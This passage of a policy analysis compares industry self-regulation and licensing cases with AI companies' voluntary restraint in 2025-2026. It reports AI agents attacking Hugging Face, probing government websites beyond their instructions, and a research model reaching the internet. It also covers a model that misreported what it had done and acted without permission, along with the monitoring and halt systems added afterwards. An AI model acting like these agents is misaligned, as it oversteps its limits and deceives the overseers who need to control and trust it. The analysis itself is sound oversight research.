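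A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reported a preliminary finding that certification reduced members' emissions. The version published in 2019 under the same title, which covers 821 plants, found no statistically detectable effect. The published result deserves more weight because it held up under several sets of assumptions.

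The disappointing results have a few possible explanations. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether it polluted less, and their customers were the companies they certified. The programme also had less to add over time, because laws covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that last problem can matter. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors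 recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie (2019). These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution.

The Gujarat plants faced a regulator that could punish them, so honest audits might achieve less without such a regulator. But the six AI companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord will choose and pay them much as the Gujarat plants originally did.

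### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A licence can fail in a similar way if the regulator relies on the company's staff. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new model in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve technical work on its behalf. In January 2011, seven months before Boeing launched the 737 MAX, the National Commission praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

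By then Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 40. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

Boeing was in a hurry to bring out the 737 MAX because its rival Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient plane. It also wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

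A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because a new function might require more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

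In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The government gave these representatives legal authority, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The threat of such a loss had not made Boeing cautious enough beforehand, probably because few people there expected the FAA to find out in time. In the condition for keeping a costly promise, *F* was very large but *p* was small.

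Besides the problems with delegation, the House committee described FAA managers overruling their own engineers after Boeing objected, so a regulator with more staff could still have deferred to the company. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA limited production to 38 of the planes a month and kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42.

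### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

The Federal Reserve used a similar limit to force leadership changes at Wells Fargo. In 2016 the bank admitted that employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened many accounts without customers' permission. Regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million, less than 1% of its annual profit.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve went much further, barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its board's oversight and its risk management. The bank had to submit plans for both, carry them out, and have an independent reviewer examine the results. It also agreed to replace four directors that year.

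The bank at first expected the Federal Reserve to lift the limit in 2019, but it stayed in place until June 2025. Meanwhile, the bank changed its chief executive twice, and its chair resigned in 2020 after a congressional investigation criticised the board. Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, said the bank had added about 10,000 people to its risk and control staff and was spending $2.5 billion a year more on this work than in 2018.

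Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that the limit had already cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profit, and the limit lasted almost five more years. While it was in place, JPMorgan Chase, the bank's largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion. The cost of the limit kept rising until the Federal Reserve was satisfied, so Wells Fargo could not treat it as a one-off expense, as it could a fine. When the limit ended, the bank gave each full-time employee a $2,000 award.

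The limit did not quickly make Wells Fargo well run. In December 2022 the federal consumer protection bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling loans and accounts, partly for conduct after 2018. Regulators had also been slow to act. An internal review by the bank's main supervisor found that its examiners knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and did not follow them up properly.

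### When a licence strengthened an internal body

The table leaves out the repairs that followed Boeing's crashes, because it is about whether the safeguard worked beforehand.

| | Could outsiders see the problem? | Could they stop revenue? | Whose judgement did they rely on? | What happened to internal oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Partly; contractors revealed the worst of it | Yes, by closing the plant | The NRC's own, alongside INPO's | New leaders and a nuclear committee on the board |
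| Responsible Care | Emissions, yes; safety practices, hardly | Not through the programme | Members', then auditors' | Certified systems, with no clear effect on emissions |
| Boeing before the crashes | Only part of what Boeing's staff knew | Yes, by refusing certification | Largely Boeing employees' | Staff who represented the FAA felt pressure |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but they acted years late | They could stop growth | The Federal Reserve's own, plus an independent review | New directors and a much larger risk staff |

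Internal oversight became stronger where officials could see the problem, take away the company's revenue or growth, and check for themselves whether the company had fixed the problem. The FAA could take away revenue or growth but had limited ability to do the other two. Responsible Care's organisers could do none of the three. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which describes Andrew King's research, similarly lists impartial evaluation and a threat from regulators or campaigners among the features of effective programmes.

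Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the two successes came after scandals, when executives were in a weak position to resist. At both Peach Bottom and Wells Fargo, the regulator had failed for years to stop the misconduct. There is therefore better evidence that licensing can repair an internal body than that it prevents the first failure.

Political pressure can also weaken the regulator. Camacho (2025), in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*, reports that the NRC agreed to look only at new risks when it reviews reactor designs the Department of Energy has already approved. Some scientists and former regulators fear this will erode independent review.

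### How AI differs

A few companies develop the most advanced AI. That should make them easier to inspect than thousands of chemical plants, but it also makes each one harder to replace. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric bought power elsewhere. A government that relied on one developer's models for cyber defence might hesitate to shut that developer down.

AI developers also compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did in the 1980s, when most had a local monopoly and could lend engineers to one another without losing customers. An AI researcher who inspected a rival would learn valuable secrets. The National Commission had a similar worry about oil companies, and also worried that cooperation on safety could lead to antitrust claims. An accident at one nuclear plant threatened every nuclear utility, whereas an AI company might gain customers after a rival's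 accident.

AI technology also changes much faster. Peach Bottom's reactors had been running for 13 years when the NRC closed them, and the agency then took 18 months to accept a plan for restarting them. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold. A regulator that needed 18 months would still be judging a model after its developer had replaced it several times.

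Officials also have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. The NRC can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and bank examiners can count bad loans. AI developers have found their own tests for dangerous capabilities hard to interpret, and many of the people who understand those tests best work for the developers. A new licensing agency might therefore depend on company staff from the start, as the FAA did at Boeing. INPO avoided some of this dependence by paying industry salaries, but AI salaries are much higher.

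The limit on Wells Fargo suggests one way to manage without such a measure. The Federal Reserve had to judge whether the bank's board and risk managers were doing their jobs, not predict its next scandal. A regulator could likewise cap the computing power a developer uses for training until its safety committee had its own staff and received every incident report. Outsiders could check both conditions without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The developer would fall behind its competitors, though, as Wells Fargo did. Hardly anyone minded when JPMorgan took business from Wells Fargo, but a government that thinks it is in a race with China might object strongly if a cap slowed one of its leading AI companies.

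## Costly restraint that no law or contract required

Regulators in older industries got results by threatening a company's revenue, but AI companies have sometimes given up revenue when no regulator had told them to. If they do this reliably, internal safety bodies may not need outside enforcement. A convincing counterexample to the claim that they need it would be an expensive decision that a company made because of its own safety body or policy, while no outsider was threatening it. The best candidates are decisions by Anthropic in 2025 and by both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

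### Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with its new ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring the protections, so it added them as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later. It had decided to take this precaution soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that February.

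There is no public sign that the safeguards delayed the release. They required extra computing, because classifiers had to check requests and answers, and they blocked some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate". Sharma and colleagues had reported in a January 2025 paper that a research version of the classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic limited these burdens by covering only biological weapons at first and exempting some vetted customers. It also released a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its older protections.

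Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. No official was threatening Anthropic. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from launch day, points out that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models, and the EU's requirements did not apply until August. So a voluntary policy changed how Anthropic launched its best model. But the sacrifice was fairly small, and a company that sells mainly to businesses can benefit from a reputation for care.

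### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of its abilities worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, before staff began using the model widely on February 24. On April 7 Anthropic announced that only selected organisations that maintain important software would get access, and only for cybersecurity.

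Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial guide, counts 12 founding partners and roughly 40 other vetted organisations. They paid $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to *Behold Mythos!*, by late June Anthropic was selling the public Claude Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with extra precautions, for $10 and $50. That was at most about eleven weeks after the April announcement.

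Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost because of the restriction. Its sales still grew very quickly, though an earlier public release would presumably have added to them.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold Mythos back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's assessment under that policy gave it little reason to hold the model back. Anthropic concluded, for example, that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. Mythos is therefore a good counterexample to the view that companies never hold back unless forced to. It is much weaker evidence that safety policies work, because Anthropic's executives did more than their policy required.

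### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly and then decided case by case what else could restart. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) on the latest models it planned to release. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave safety research priority.

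The second pause began a month later. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. It announced the pause within hours, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In November, however, OpenAI said the pause had run from September 20 to October 1 and had followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, OpenAI stopped training five days before it disclosed the website incidents. This makes the pause harder to dismiss as public relations, although OpenAI may already have known that bad news was coming.

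OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it alone decided when that condition was met. On September 28 it published its first guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, but it still described full safety cases as "aspirational". OpenAI resumed training three days later.

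Also on September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model that it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers found in internal testing that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on future models instead. Abandoning a nearly finished model probably cost more than a two-week pause, because OpenAI had already paid to train it.

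### A faster way to stop a model

OpenAI's November account also covered the safeguards it had added since the summer at three stages: research, use by staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

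Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The November system is much faster than this once someone gives the order. But OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face attack was that nobody gave the order, even after staff had noticed suspicious activity. With the automatic stop, nobody has to make that decision when a model reaches the internet. For most other dangers, someone still has to decide that the evidence justifies interrupting expensive work.

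### Why did the companies hold back?

| Decision | What the company held back | For how long | Who decided | Outside threat at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing, but it added safeguards | No known delay | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Very little |
| Mythos, April 2026 | General release | Up to about 11 weeks, until a similar public model | Management, reportedly with the trustees' encouragement | Small state fines and possible lawsuits |
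| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI, which named no particular body | Public incident, questions from California, new EU fines |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI, which named no particular body | More incidents and a formal state investigation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October release | Permanently, according to Zeff | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | The same investigation, and a White House meeting the next day |

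Fear of liability could explain much of what OpenAI did. A company that has lost control of its agents once would find it very hard to convince a court that it could not have foreseen a second attack. The EU's fines had taken effect shortly before the first pause was announced, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was formally investigating by the time of the second. No official is known to have demanded a pause, but OpenAI had good reason to consider how officials would view its conduct.

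An incident can also change a company's decision without changing its values or the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would cost $300 million and an escape would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. If managers put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected loss is $50 million, so they carry on. If an incident persuades them that the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $500 million, and pausing saves money. The public benefits from the pause either way, but a company shows that it takes warnings seriously only if it stops before its first incident.

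Some of the restraint was also technically necessary. OpenAI's research systems had failed to contain its agents, so it would have had to repair those systems even if it cared only about protecting its own computers. The need for repairs explains the restraint in the first few days better than in the rest of the summer. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold partly to collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended, which goes well beyond repairing a network.

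Reputation probably mattered too. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives met President Trump and Altman addressed the company's developer conference. But the model's faults would have been bad for business anyway, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and calls it "peculiar that we even debate this". If that comparison is right, OpenAI deserves some credit for its testing, but the decision does not show that it would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

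Commercial advantage is a more plausible explanation for Mythos. Anthropic charged its partners a high price, attracted a lot of attention, and gave large companies a reason to work with it. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone if the model was expensive to run. However, a company interested only in profit would probably have sold the model to anyone willing to pay that price, for any legal purpose. It could also have avoided the question by saying less about the model's abilities. Sincere concern therefore seems to have been an important part of the decision, even if Anthropic also benefited.

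Even when no specific law or regulator required restraint, every decision carried some threat of outside enforcement, because anyone harmed by a company's negligence may be able to sue. If Anthropic had released Mythos and criminals had used it to shut down a hospital, for example, the company could have expected lawsuits.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can be an effective check when executives listen to them, as when researchers' concerns led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. Employees see problems early and are hard to replace. They can also work against a safety body, as they did when their threat to leave helped restore Altman in 2023. Employees who disagree with the executives are in a much weaker position, because the company can fire them.

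On October 1, the day OpenAI's second pause ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not disclose what the information was or who had received it. On October 9 it described a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

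The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports Korbak saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

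Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that lets evaluators examine its most dangerous models needs confidentiality rules, and safety researchers can break them too. A leaked description of a weakness in OpenAI's defences could help an attacker. But the company has not said which rule the researchers broke, so their former colleagues have little guidance on what they may tell an evaluator. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

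An outside evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for. METR could request records of the July tests, but an employee might know about a strange result in a test METR had never heard of. If employees answer only the exact questions they receive, evaluators and the officials who read their reports will learn of fewer problems, and enforcement will become less likely even with no change in the law.

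The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. Working there could make evaluators less dependent on what individual employees volunteer. The four organisations that OpenAI has admitted so far may notice more than evaluators who rely on documents the company sends. But OpenAI still controls their access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

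### Which disclosures the law protected

SB 53 protects safety staff only when they report to officials or to certain people within the company. An older, broader California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a public body or to someone in the company with the power to investigate it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

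METR is not a public body or part of OpenAI, so neither law clearly protected the researchers' conversations with it. Their letter went to people inside the company, but only after they had lost their jobs. An employee who gave the same information to Bonta's office would have had a much stronger legal claim. However, an attorney general's office may have no one who can interpret the results of a technical test, which is METR's specialty.

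Federal law adds little protection for staff who raise safety concerns. It protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on investors, which now includes Anthropic's staff if they report that the company misled shareholders about safety. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect staff who report dangers from AI even when nobody has broken a law, but Congress is not known to have passed it.

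Employees may also stay silent for financial reasons. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, until Vox reported on the terms in May 2024 and OpenAI dropped them. Even without such a threat, an employee with millions of dollars in shares loses money if a public warning lowers the company's value, and whistleblower laws do not compensate for that loss.

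### What the companies will not do alone

Both companies have said they can slow down only so much while their rivals continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety improves and people's own abilities grow. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position and argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It hopes developers can use this, alongside other tests, to agree on when a model needs more scrutiny.

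Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its general promise to pause. Its founders' letter to investors allows it to slow down but does not require it to. Each company has held back alone for weeks, but neither promises to do so for long if its rivals keep going.

Their argument about competition is reasonable, but it gives each company an excuse to wait for the others. Several of the academics quoted by the Science Media Centre concluded that companies should not make these decisions alone. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and complained that companies' talk of slowing down had produced little change. Barez also warned that companies might try to shape regulation for their own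 benefit. This is a risk with any standard a leading developer proposes, including one based on a score it already knows how to measure.

### Which decisions count as survival in use?

The protections for Opus 4 count as a case where a safety policy held up when applied. Anthropic followed its policy under almost no outside threat, even though this made its best model somewhat more expensive to run and less convenient to use. This is the clearest case of such restraint, but probably also the one that cost the company the least.

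OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra also counts, because internal testing and the safety staff's objections stopped a model that was weeks from release. But the company was under investigation and had just paused training after another incident, so the decision does not show that outside enforcement is unnecessary. The August slowdown counts only in part, because the attack on Hugging Face would probably have forced some of the same changes without any framework. The September pause is more ambiguous because no known rule or committee required it.

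Mythos is also ambiguous because Anthropic's executives were already willing to bear the cost, as they were with the Pentagon's terms, so no safety body had to overrule them. OpenAI's safety committee may have overruled executives when it requested two delays, but too little is public about the delays to tell.
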